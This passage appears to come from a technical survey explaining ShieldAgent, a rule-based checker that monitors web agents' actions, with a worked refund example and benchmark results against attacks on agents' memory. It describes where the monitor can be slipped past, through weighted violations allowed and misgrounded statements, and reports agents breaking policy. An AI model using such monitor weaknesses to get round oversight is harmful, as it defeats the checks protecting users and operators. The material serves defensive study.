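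### ShieldAgent

ShieldAgent also has a language model write the rules. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, describe a system that checks the actions of web agents in five steps:

1. Before any run, GPT-4o extracts individual policies from documents and turns them into LTL rules. It then makes vague rules more precise and merges duplicates, and human experts may correct the result.
2. The software groups the rules by action, so that a proposed refund, for example, triggers only the rules about refunds.
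3. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent determines whether each basic statement is true. It can search the run's history, ask a model a yes-or-no question or call a content filter.
4. A program checks each rule against these values.
5. ShieldAgent combines the results into one decision, giving each rule a weight learned from labelled runs.

The last step compares acting with not acting. Each option scores the total weight of the rules it satisfies, and the software converts the two scores into probabilities. ShieldAgent allows the action if

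P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold the user sets. If not acting satisfies every rule and acting breaks rules with a total weight of w, the difference is −(eʷ − 1)/(eʷ + 1).

Suppose GPT-4o extracts two rules from the shop's handbook. One allows a refund only after approval and has a weight of 3. The other, a misreading of some advice on politeness, allows a refund only after the agent has thanked the customer, and has a weight of 0.1. With ε at −0.1, the decisions are:

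| Situation | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, customer thanked | 0 | allow |
| Approved, customer not thanked | −0.05 | allow |
| Not approved, customer thanked | −0.91 | block |

The weights keep a badly translated rule from blocking legitimate refunds. Chen and colleagues introduced them because treating every extracted rule as absolute could cause many false alarms. However, the weights mean that ShieldAgent may allow an action even after its formal check has found a violation, so it cannot offer Agent-C's guarantee. The weights also don't correct grounding errors. If the model interprets "seems fair, go ahead" as approval for the money when the manager meant the kettle, the refund passes both rules.

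Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded runs in which attackers had manipulated a web agent, along with safe runs for comparison. Its rivals included GuardAgent, an observer agent that is itself a language model. These are the results for attacks on the agent's memory:

| Checker | Accuracy | False alarms | Broken rules identified | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole policy | 73% | 8% | 32% | 6 s |
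| GPT-4o, asked about each rule in turn | 82% | 18% | 69% | 75 s |
| GuardAgent | 81% | 14% | 56% | 62 s |
| ShieldAgent | 90% | 6% | 88% | 31 s |

When GPT-4o was given the whole policy at once, it often judged a run correctly without identifying the rule the run broke, which would make its verdicts hard to contest or act on. The attacks aimed to break rules already extracted from the policies, so the test gives little information about rules that extraction missed.

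ShieldAgent also ran alongside a live agent and gave it feedback after each step. On a shopping site, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 47% to 65%. On GitLab, a platform for software projects, it rose from 23% to 51%, so the agent still broke the policy in almost half of its completed tasks there.
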